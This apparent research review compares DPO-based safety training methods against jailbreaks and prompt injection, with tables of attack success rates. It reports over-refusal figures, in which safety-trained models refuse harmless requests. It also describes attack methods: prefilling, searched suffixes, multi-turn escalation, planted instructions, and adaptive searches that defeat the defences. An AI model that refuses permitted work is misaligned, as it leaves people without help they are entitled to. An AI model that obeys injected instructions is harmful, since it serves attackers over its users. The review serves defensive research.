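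Suppose beta is 0.5, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats while the refusal's hasn't changed. DPO's weight on both responses has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. DOOR's weight on the harmful answer has dropped to 0.013, but its weight on the refusal is still 1, so the push to make the refusal more likely weakens only as the refusal's probability approaches 1.

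A second version, W-DOOR, weights the tokens of the refusal individually:

$$w_t = \left(\frac{q_t}{p_t}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the reference policy gives to token $t$ of the refusal, and $q_t$ is the token's probability under an ideally safe policy, which a DPO-trained model can approximate. If $\tau = 5$ and a token is 32 times as likely under the DPO-trained model as under the reference policy, its weight is 2. "Cannot" is a typical example of such a token, while tokens that would appear in any response get less weight.

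### Results on Gemma and Llama

Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B that already refused some requests, using 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. They jailbroke a copy of each model and used it to generate the rejected answers. In the table, "SFT" means supervised fine-tuning with recovery examples. HellaSwag tests common sense, and XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

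| Model | Prefilling ASR | Searched suffix ASR | Searched fluent prompt ASR | Multi-turn ASR | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama, SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama, DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama, DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
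| Llama, W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemma, original | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemma, SFT | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma, DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% | 44.6% | 47.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemma, DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 52.5% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| Gemma, W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 44.0% |

DPO did worst of the four trained versions against prefilling, but it still cut the attack's success rate by more than half. Against suffixes found by search, it did about as well as SFT. In multi-turn attacks, where the conversation starts innocently and escalates, only W-DOOR on Gemma helped much. On Llama, W-DOOR's lead over DPO was about seven conversations. Training may have helped less against multi-turn attacks because all of the training examples were single requests.

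Most of DOOR's advantage against prefilling comes from the extra data and the likelihood term, both of which SFT already has. On Llama, SFT cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 7.1%, and adding NPO cut it only to 5.5%. NPO helped more against suffix attacks, lowering their success rate from 14.3% to 9.3%. Zhao and colleagues also trained each method with and without recovery examples. The examples helped every method against prefilling, but helped DPO less than SFT. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusal tokens less probability than the original model did, as the second objection predicts. The loss therefore seems to limit what DPO learns from this kind of data.

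The over-refusal figures deserve less trust. The figures for DOOR and W-DOOR are identical on the two models to three decimal places, which may be a copying error. The original Llama's 41% refusal rate is also surprisingly high for a test of harmless prompts.

The researchers built the suffix, fluent-prompt and multi-turn attacks against the original models and reused them on the trained ones, so an attacker who adapted to DOOR could probably do better. One of Zhao and colleagues' own comparisons suggests that prefilling is a less reliable indicator of general robustness than they consider it to be. Representation rerouting, which changes a model's internal representations of harmful text, let through 33.8% of prefilling attacks on Llama, but only 4.5% of suffix attacks and none of the searched fluent prompts. It let through 21.3% of multi-turn attacks, less than half as many as W-DOOR. However,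 its training data resembled the suffix test, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

### Keeping DPO and adding jailbreaks to the data

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center kept the DPO loss unchanged and changed the prompts. They collected 2,949 harmful requests and rewrote them in about 20 jailbreak styles. They then ran the training prompts through Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The developers had already trained all four models with DPO. Whenever a model gave an unsafe answer, the team used that answer as the rejected response and a safe response from an unrelated model as the preferred one. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

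The test used topics and attack styles absent from the training data. The attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, and for every model except the small Qwen, most of the drop came in the first 2,000 training pairs. After training, even the most successful attack style succeeded only about 5% of the time. The largest of these runs cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one. Adding pairs helped more than adding attack styles. Model family mattered more than size, and the small Llama became safer than the large Qwen after 1,000 pairs.

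This result is much better than that of the earlier refusal experiment, in which DPO made two models refuse less. This is probably because each preference pair here contrasts a safe response with an unsafe one that the model gave, whereas most pairs in the earlier experiment contained two refusals.

The judge, Llama Guard, agreed with human raters on only 78% of the responses the raters were willing to classify, while the raters agreed with one another 75% of the time. A final rate of 5% could therefore be noticeably inaccurate, although judge error is less likely to explain drops of up to 30 points. The attacks were also fixed templates.

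Generalisation to new jailbreak styles can be weaker. In *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model resisted a jailbreak strategy based on logical rationalisation only 6% of the time. DPO on other strategies raised this to 39%, a large improvement for an unseen strategy, but the attack still worked on most attempts.

Too much safety data made some models refuse harmless requests, and how much is too much evidently depends on the model. The large Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that look toxic, rose above 20% with nearly 4,000 pairs. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expanded the data to 50,000 examples, the small Llama refused up to 35% of the standard set and 70% of a harder one. The large Qwen's refusals stayed stable even at 100,000 examples, though its score on a group of general benchmarks fell by around 10%.

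### Adding reasoning to the preference data

Several groups suspect that models reject harmful prompts based on surface features, and that a model that worked out why a request was harmful would be harder to fool. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models to write out their reasoning before answering. They then sampled several responses to each jailbreak prompt and had a judge model score the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the whole response.

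About 15% of the unsafe responses combined sound reasoning with a harmful answer, or the reverse. Ordinary DPO compares whole responses and can't tell which part went wrong. Alignment-weighted DPO (AW-DPO) computes a separate DPO loss for each part:

$$\ell_{\text{AW-DPO}} = w_{\text{reasoning}}\, \ell_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{reasoning}} + w_{\text{answer}}\, \ell_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}$$

The weights on the reasoning and the final answer are proportional to how much the preferred and rejected responses differ in harmfulness on each part. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the final answers by 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

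The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over SORRY-Bench's unaltered requests and 20 kinds of attack, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Before DPO, the plain DPO model had ordinary safety fine-tuning without reasoning.

| Training | Llama-2-7B ASR | Llama-2-7B MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B ASR | Llama-3.1-8B MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.3% | 17.8% | 39.0% | 38.7% |
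| Safety fine-tuning | 26.0% | 43.8% | 9.2% | 60.5% |
| Safety fine-tuning, then DPO | 9.1% | 41.5% | 1.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety fine-tuning with reasoning | 7.6% | 44.1% | 5.4% | 58.9% |
| Safety fine-tuning with reasoning, then AW-DPO | 3.4% | 45.2% | 0.8% | 58.3% |

Reasoning helped both models before any preference training. But on Llama-3.1-8B, plain DPO without reasoning lowered the attack success rate to 1.0%, so reasoning and weighting together added almost nothing. On Llama-2-7B, reasoning and weighting helped mostly with requests in other languages, where attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time against the DPO model and 4.1% against the AW-DPO model. Evidently, DPO alone can protect a model well against a broad range of fixed attacks when the training prompts include jailbreaks.

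In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how much safety reasoning a model needs. In Qwen3-1.7B, safety-related sentences made up 36.8% of the reasoning when the model refused a plain harmful request and 17.6% when it complied. More elaborate attacks led to longer reasoning, with a smaller share of it about safety. Wei and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that the amount of safety reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the number of harmless ideas wrapped around the request.

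Risk-aware preference optimisation (RAPO) trains with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO and, despite its name, doesn't use preference pairs. One reward depends on whether the safety reasoning is neither too shallow nor too long for the complexity of the prompt. Another is for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

| Model | Attacks from WildJailbreak | Attacks from SORRY-Bench | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MMLU-Pro |
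|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 62.3% | 16.6% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 7.4% | 2.7% | 90.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 70.9% | 49.5% | 97.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RAPO | 15.8% | 3.7% | 91.2% | 41.1% |

The WildJailbreak results slightly overstate the method's effectiveness, because some of the training prompts came from the same project. On that test, the smaller Qwen's ASR was 22.3% with only the reward for the final response and 15.8% when the reward for suitable reasoning was added, so the second reward accounts for 6.5 points of the 55-point improvement.

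Wei and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks, in which another model keeps revising the prompt. The smaller Qwen complied with none of the plain requests in JailbreakBench, but the adaptive attacks on those requests succeeded 17% and 19% of the time. Another defence, which trains the model to infer the user's intent, did slightly better than RAPO against one of the two attacks, which succeeded 14% of the time.

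*ShallowDefend* (2026) also has the model assess a request before deciding. The effect of training is then strongest around that decision rather than in the opening words, which connects the work on reasoning with the work on depth.

### Does robustness cost usefulness?

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that some vulnerability may be unavoidable in a useful model. They treat a prompt as a point in embedding space. A refusal-escape direction is a small movement from that point that makes the model more likely to answer, even though it still classifies the request as harmful.

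In symbols, let $v$ be the direction that increases the tendency to answer fastest, and let $U$ contain the directions that affect the model's reading of harm. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of $v$ after removing its component in $U$:

$$R = v - P_U v$$

Suppose prompts have only two coordinates, the model's harm estimate depends only on the first, and $v = (-3, 1)$. Setting the first coordinate of $v$ to zero gives $R = (0, 1)$. An attacker can move a prompt along $R$ to make an answer more likely without changing the model's harm estimate.

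Removing every such direction would require $R$ to be zero throughout the region of harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues show that the model's attention and feed-forward layers would then have to compute one particular function there. To be useful on harmless prompts, the model also needs those layers to compute some function on them. The functions are analytic, meaning smooth enough that their values on any small region determine them everywhere on a connected domain. If the two requirements correspond to different analytic functions, no single set of parameters can meet both.

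The theorem concerns exact elimination and is not specific to DPO. Two analytic functions can be almost equal in one region and far apart in another, so the theorem doesn't rule out a useful model whose escape directions are too weak to exploit. It also assumes that both functions are fixed in advance, though many different behaviours on harmless prompts would be acceptable.

The researchers examined successful jailbreaks of five models and found that refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering. But their test treated $U$ as a single fixed direction, computed from the original harmful prompt. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, removing one direction usually changes very little, so a result near 100% is partly due to the method.

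The experiments show that making models more robust can make them less useful, but the loss for a given gain in robustness varies. RAPO reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that Qwen3-8B answered by 9 percentage points. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DPO lowered Gemma's HellaSwag score by nearly 6 points, while W-DOOR lowered it by half as much and made the model more resistant to every class of attack. A method can evidently make a model less useful without making it more robust, so there is room to improve these methods before they reach any theoretical limit.

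### Loss, data and depth

The training data explains the largest share of the failures. Ordinary DPO on preference pairs built from jailbreaks protected models, though unevenly, against attack styles that were not in the training data. When every training example was a single request, DPO barely reduced the success of multi-turn attacks on Llama, but the same was true of supervised fine-tuning and DOOR.

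Shallow refusal explains prefilling attacks well and part of the success of suffix attacks, since training on recovery examples reduces both. It doesn't explain multi-turn attacks well, because the same examples lowered the attack success rate on Llama by only one point. Refusal is shallow partly because of the training data, since a model that never sees an interrupted answer is unlikely to learn to interrupt one. Models trained with RLHF or supervised fine-tuning have the same weakness.

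The narrower problem that remains with the DPO loss is that it pushes the model less strongly towards the refusal itself. This is clearest after a harmful opening, where 21.0% of attacks on Llama succeeded with DPO, compared with 7.1% with supervised fine-tuning. Part of that gap may come from a difference in training data, since it is unclear from the comparison whether the DPO model had the recovery examples. On the two search-based attacks, the methods were within one percentage point of each other on both models, except for a 2.8-point gap for fluent prompts on Gemma.

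## Prompt injection against models defended with DPO

Developers can use DPO to train a model to ignore nearly all the prompt injections in a standard test set, but attackers who adapt their injections to the trained model still succeed most of the time.

### Why injection is a clean test

Judging responses to prompt injection takes much less discretion than judging responses in refusal data, because people often disagree about whether a model should refuse a request. With prompt injection, the model should do what the user asked and ignore any instruction in the data. Suppose a user asks whether a restaurant review is positive or negative, and the review is favourable but ends with "Name the capital of Peru." The model should answer "Positive", not "Lima".

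*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat resistance to prompt injection as a preference that DPO could teach. A program can build and label the preference pairs without human help because it inserts the injected instruction itself and can therefore distinguish it from the user's.

The two responses also differ far more than those in the earlier refusal experiment, where most pairs contained two refusals and DPO made the models refuse less. "Positive" and "Lima" answer different questions, so lowering the probability of one shouldn't lower that of the other. On Llama-7B, SecAlign lowered the average log-probability of the rejected responses to about −300 without affecting that of the preferred ones.

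### SecAlign step by step

1. The application puts the user's instruction and the outside data in separate channels, which are parts of the prompt divided by special markers. An attacker can write only in the data channel.
2. A program takes an ordinary example from a public dataset, consisting of an instruction, some data and a good response.
3. It picks a second example at random and plants that example's instruction at the end of the first example's data. In 10% of cases, it also adds text that imitates a finished answer, so that the planted instruction looks like the start of a new task.
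4. The dataset's response to the user's instruction becomes the preferred response, and its response to the planted instruction becomes the rejected one.
5. The developer trains the model on these pairs with the DPO loss. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, with the undefended model as the reference policy.

StruQ, an earlier defence, used similar prompts but only supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this is too weak for a language model. When a classifier with two answers makes one more likely, it must make the other less likely. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, so making one more likely need not make any particular other response much less likely. In the Llama-7B test, StruQ lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses only to about −140.

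Ideally, the model would train on the most damaging injection for every example, and so minimise a form of the adversarial risk defined earlier. SecAlign minimises something easier:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(x), y_w, y_l)\big]$$

$A$ inserts an instruction using the fixed recipe above. Searching for a strong injection with a leading method of the time took over 30 minutes per example, too slow for training. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that their simple attacks only "loosely represent" the most damaging ones. SecAlign therefore still minimizes the ordinary DPO loss averaged over training examples, which now include attacks.

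### SecAlign's results in 2024

The first tests used 208 tasks. Each attack planted an instruction to print "Hacked!" and succeeded if the response began with that word. SecAlign reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of handwritten attacks to zero. The table shows the ASR of the strongest of three attacks that used automated optimisation.

| Defence | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
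| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

SecAlign didn't reduce either model's win rate on ordinary requests. StruQ and SecAlign started from the same models and used the same dataset, so the comparison is good evidence that training against a rejected response helps.

The researchers optimised the attacks against each defended model with full access to its weights. But they used only one planted instruction, and results from three attack methods can't establish how well a better method would work.

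### Meta-SecAlign and the last instruction

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to larger models and found a serious loss of performance that earlier tests had missed. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the model acts as an agent, using tools to handle tasks such as emails and payments. With no attack under way, Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of the tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% after it.

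In training, SecAlign always puts the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a model that ignores the last instruction in the prompt gets as low a DPO loss as one that ignores instructions in the data channel. An agent's prompt often begins with the developer's instructions and ends with the user's request, so the trained model ignored that request and returned an empty response.

Meta-SecAlign keeps SecAlign's DPO loss but changes the training data in two ways. It places about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the input data. It also has the undefended model write both responses in each preference pair, one to the user's request without the injection and one to the injected instruction alone. SecAlign used stored responses from an outdated OpenAI model.

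The 70-billion-parameter model needed both changes to complete 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks. It completed 15.5% with the new responses but every injection at the end, and the same share with varied injection positions but the old responses.

Training on GPT-5's responses worked less well than training on the model's own, with 57.7% of tasks completed. It also protected less well on SEP, a benchmark of text tasks with planted instructions, where attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time instead of 4.0%. The cause is probably the response shift described earlier, in which DPO suppresses responses that Llama wouldn't have written anyway. Poor answers are an unlikely cause because GPT-5 is the stronger model.

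The next table compares the three versions of Llama-3.3-70B. InjecAgent is another benchmark of tool use, and WASP tests web browsing.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Tasks completed, WASP | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Win rate on ordinary requests | 44.2% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| ASR, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
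| ASR, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| ASR, SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

SecAlign's attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is weak evidence of robustness, because the model rarely does anything, including what an attacker wants. Meta-SecAlign's task completion rate of 84.5% is also a little misleading, because the undefended Llama often failed to produce a working tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop, and the training happened to fix both faults. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign training reduced the number of completed tasks by one or two out of 97.

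The protection transferred to agents that use tools, even though all the training examples were plain text tasks. The model could also still work with text that contains commands. When asked to rewrite commands without obeying them, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

A gradient-based search, which requires access to the weights, succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 20.7% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 47.1% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues say that strong adaptive attacks still work.

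### Static and adaptive attacks on the same model

Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*, October 2026) ran much harder tests of Meta-SecAlign on SEP. The static test tried six fixed templates on each of 9,160 examples and counted the attack as successful if any template worked. The adaptive tests used 1,024 examples and three kinds of attack. Two were searches in which a language model revised its injections after seeing the results, with up to 800 attempts per example. The third used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against the defended model, then allowed it ten attempts per example. None of these attacks needed Meta-SecAlign's weights.

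| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 98.1% | 1.8% | 98.9% | 2.9% |
| Genetic search, ASR@800 | 100% | 89.1% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Tree search, ASR@800 | 100% | 84.6% | 100% | 90.1% |
| Trained attacker, ASR@10 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 94.0% |

The same defended Llama therefore has an ASR of 1.8% or 95.1%, depending on the attack.

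The larger number of attempts could explain some of this gap. If each static template had an independent 0.3% chance of success, six of them would give the observed 1.8%, and 800 attempts at the same rate would give 91%. But ten attempts would give only 3%, so the trained attacker must have found much better injections. Its training had used about 15,000 attempts on 100 other examples.

A lenient judge is also an unlikely explanation. Chen, Peng and colleagues counted a success only if all nine verdicts from three judge models agreed. They checked 1,024 of the search results by hand and found no errors.

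On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign lowered the static attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen3.6-27B from 26.9% to 2.2%. Under the genetic search, the ASR@800 was 78.8% with the defence and 81.3% without it. That is a difference of two of the 80 test cases, which could easily be chance.

Meta-SecAlign also gave little protection against some fixed attacks. On 1,838 cases from DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks with strong injections written in advance, it lowered the attack success rate against Qwen only from 50.8% to 45.9%. It helped least when the planted instruction was close to the user's task. In one case, the user asked for a diagnosis, the planted text asked for a plausible but wrong one, and the defended model named the wrong condition.

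Sizhe Chen is the first author of all three papers, so the most damaging evidence against Meta-SecAlign comes partly from its own developers. They were introducing a successor and had some reason to show the older method at its worst, but other researchers have also found a large gap between its performance on static and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B had success rates of up to 50% against the defences that did best on static attacks, including Meta-SecAlign. The paper tested adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability and static attacks on 420, so the selection accounts for some of the difference. In 2025, Pandya and colleagues also broke fine-tuned defences of this kind, using access to the models' weights.

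### How the average improves without the worst case

Suppose an attacker could word a planted instruction in 1,000 ways, and the undefended model obeys 300 of them. After DPO training, it obeys three. The average success rate has fallen from 30% to 0.3%, but the worst case is unchanged because at least one wording still works. An attacker who tried 800 wordings at random would find at least one of the three about 99% of the time, and one who learned from the failures would probably need fewer attempts.

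Each injection wording that stops working lowers the average attack success rate, but the worst case on a task improves only when no wording works. A static test samples a few wordings, usually familiar ones, while an adaptive attack searches for one that still works.

The training loss does not show whether a model still obeys injections other than those in its training data. When Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on simple planted instructions, the average log-probability of the rejected responses fell to about −400. If the reference policy had given them −100, for example, and the log-probability of the preferred responses had not changed, the margin would be 30 with a beta of 0.1, and the gradient weight would be about one in ten trillion. The model would learn almost nothing more from such pairs, even if it still obeyed many other injections.

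*Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* attributes this weakness to the narrow range of training templates. The model learns to reject text that resembles those templates, so an attacker can keep the same goal and reword the attack until it no longer resembles them. The results on DTaP fit this explanation, because its attacks differed from those in training, even though they were fixed.

Bad labels are unlikely to explain this failure, because the labels come from the same program that planted the instructions. Meta-SecAlign also did not noticeably damage the models' other abilities. Chen, Peng and colleagues think the two remaining candidates, the choice of training attacks and the loss, are both at fault. They propose adversarial training together with a modified loss called SecPO.

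The clear definition of correct behaviour also has limits, because Meta-SecAlign assumes that the application knows which text to trust. If a user says "Do the tasks in this file", the model has to follow some instructions in the file and perhaps ignore others that an attacker added. Chen, Peng and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

### Leading commercial models

AI companies report much lower attack success rates for their own recent models. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that summarised Anthropic's system card, adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that the closely related Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

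OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injections for the October 2026 version of GPT-6 Sol, or about one failure in 35. Its score on direct attacks, where the user is the attacker, was 99.99%. These rates may not apply to the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

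These percentages can't be compared directly with Meta-SecAlign's because the attacks, tasks and number of attempts differ. Digital Applied reports 200 attempts per scenario for the coding test. If 0.41% is the attack success rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the rate after all 200 attempts, the model would be very hard to attack in that setting.

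Attack success also depends on the setting and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier, the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The *Meta-SecAlign* paper directly compares its 70-billion-parameter model with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on static attacks. On the text tasks in SEP, the attack success rate was 4.0% for Meta-SecAlign, 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. On AgentDojo, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had rates of only 0.2% and 2.3%, perhaps because the companies concentrated on agents, where an injection can do more damage.

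These results don't show whether DPO helps or hurts the commercial models, because their developers don't publish complete training recipes. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Commercial systems may also have defences outside the model, such as filters that check incoming text. To measure DPO's contribution, researchers would need to test the same model with and without DPO, using the same safeguards and attacks. For now, they can do this with open models such as Llama and Qwen.

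## Training on stronger attacks and changing the reference policy

Adaptive attackers easily broke Meta-SecAlign, the DPO defence against prompt injection. Developers can either replace its simple training injections with harder ones, so that the average loss covers stronger attacks, or keep the data and change the loss, which compares the model with an undefended reference policy. In the *SecPO* paper of October 2026, Chen and colleagues tried both changes on the same models, and each helped considerably.

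### Searching for attacks inside the training loop

Adversarial training aims to minimise the loss on the most damaging version of each prompt:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; \ell\big(a(x),\, y_w,\, y_l\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of injections the attacker could plant, and $a(x)$ is the prompt with one of them in it. Nobody can compute the maximum, so at each training step the developer searches for attacks on the current model and trains on the best one found. Each step needs a new search because the previous step changed the model.

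Researchers developed this method for image classifiers. A pixel's brightness varies continuously, so the gradient shows how to adjust every pixel at once to raise the loss. Text can't be adjusted in small steps, because a token can only be swapped for another. According to Chen and colleagues, the fastest gradient-based searches for text take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, a single pass over their 19,157 training pairs would take about 320 GPU-hours. Training an attacker model by reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, because the attacker has to keep learning as the defended model improves.

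They also tried searching in embedding space, where gradients are easy to use, much as TPO does. In six trials on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, static attacks then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary DPO on simple injections. One trial cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 46.7% to 25.9%.

The successful method used other language models to search for injections. For each training example, an attacker model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and a judge model scores how far each response carries out the planted instruction. The attacker model then revises its proposals using the scores. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the highest-scoring injection goes into the training prompt. This injection is a strong attack but not necessarily the strongest, because the search maximises the judge's score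 instead of the loss and tries only a tiny sample of the possible injections.

The whole dataset therefore requires generating and scoring about 4.6 million responses. Running many searches at once cut Llama's training time to 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. There were also fees for the commercial models that served as attacker and judge. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues reused the injections found against Llama, which took 56 GPU-hours. They call this offline adversarial training, although they never searched for attacks against Qwen.

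### SecPO: scoring the reference on the clean prompt

DPO measures the policy's gains relative to the undefended model's behaviour on the same injected prompt. The undefended model often obeys the injection, so it is an odd reference for a defence. A better reference would be an ideal model that responds to an injected prompt exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one. No such model exists, but the training program can easily compute its probabilities on the training prompts by removing the injection it added and running the undefended model on the clean prompt.

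SecPO (secure preference optimisation) does this. Its loss is still $-\log \sigma(m)$, but with the margin

$$m_{\text{SecPO}} = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right).$$

DPO has $x_{\text{inj}}$ in all four places. To compare the two, let $\Delta$ be the number of nats by which the injection shifts the undefended model's preference towards the rejected response:

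$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_{\text{SecPO}} = m_{\text{DPO}} - \beta\Delta.$$

In the earlier restaurant review example, suppose "Lima" is 25 nats less likely than "Positive" when the review is clean and 15 nats more likely when it contains the planted instruction. Then $\Delta$ is 40 nats.

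The reference policy is frozen, so $\beta\Delta$ is constant for each pair, and the SecPO and DPO margins have the same gradient with respect to the parameters. Each pair therefore pushes the model in the same direction under both methods, and only the weight on that push changes, from $\sigma(-m_{\text{DPO}})$ under DPO to $\sigma(-m_{\text{DPO}} + \beta\Delta)$ under SecPO. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO margin is 2 and $\Delta$ is 40 nats, then SecPO's margin is −2 and the weight rises from 0.119 to 0.881, a factor of about 7.4.

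| DPO margin | DPO weight | SecPO weight, shift of 40 nats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.5 | 0.982 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 28 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 54 |

If an injection doesn't affect the undefended model, $\Delta$ is zero and the two losses are equal. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the injections that worked, which a higher learning rate would not do. It also keeps training on them longer, because the policy must separate the two responses by another 40 nats before the weight falls as far as it would under DPO. In training runs on the same simple injections, the average log-probability of the rejected responses fell to about −400 with DPO and −700 with SecPO.

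Chen and colleagues explain the improvement differently. They argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an insecure reference. They prove a matching equivalence for SecPO, but the proof assumes unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They acknowledge that fixed labels may not follow that model. When the same response in a pair is always preferred, as it is here, the optimal policies for both DPO and SecPO give the rejected response zero probability, whatever the reference. The practical benefit more likely comes from how the weights distribute training effort over a short run, which was a single pass through the data in these experiments.

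### The contribution of each repair

The table shows three versions of each model under the adaptive attacks described in the previous section. Usefulness is the average score on six tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, measured without attacks.

| Training | Genetic search, ASR@800 | Tree search, ASR@800 | Trained attacker, ASR@10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on simple injections | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 47.3% |
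| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO with adversarial training | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SecPO with adversarial training | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, DPO on simple injections | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, DPO with offline adversarial training | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO with offline adversarial training | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 89.1% |

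Training on better attacks accounted for most of the improvement on Llama, but on Qwen, under the genetic search, the new loss helped more than the second-hand attacks. These gaps are much larger than the sampling error, which is about 3 points either way for 1,024 examples, though Chen and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. They also don't report results for SecPO without adversarial training under these three attacks, so it isn't clear how much the new loss would help on its own.

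The usefulness averages hide small gains and losses on individual tests. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, adversarial training with DPO lowered Llama's win rate from 24.0% to 19.4%, and SecPO brought it back to 23.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 82.9% undefended, 84.4% with simple DPO and 81.3% with SecPO.

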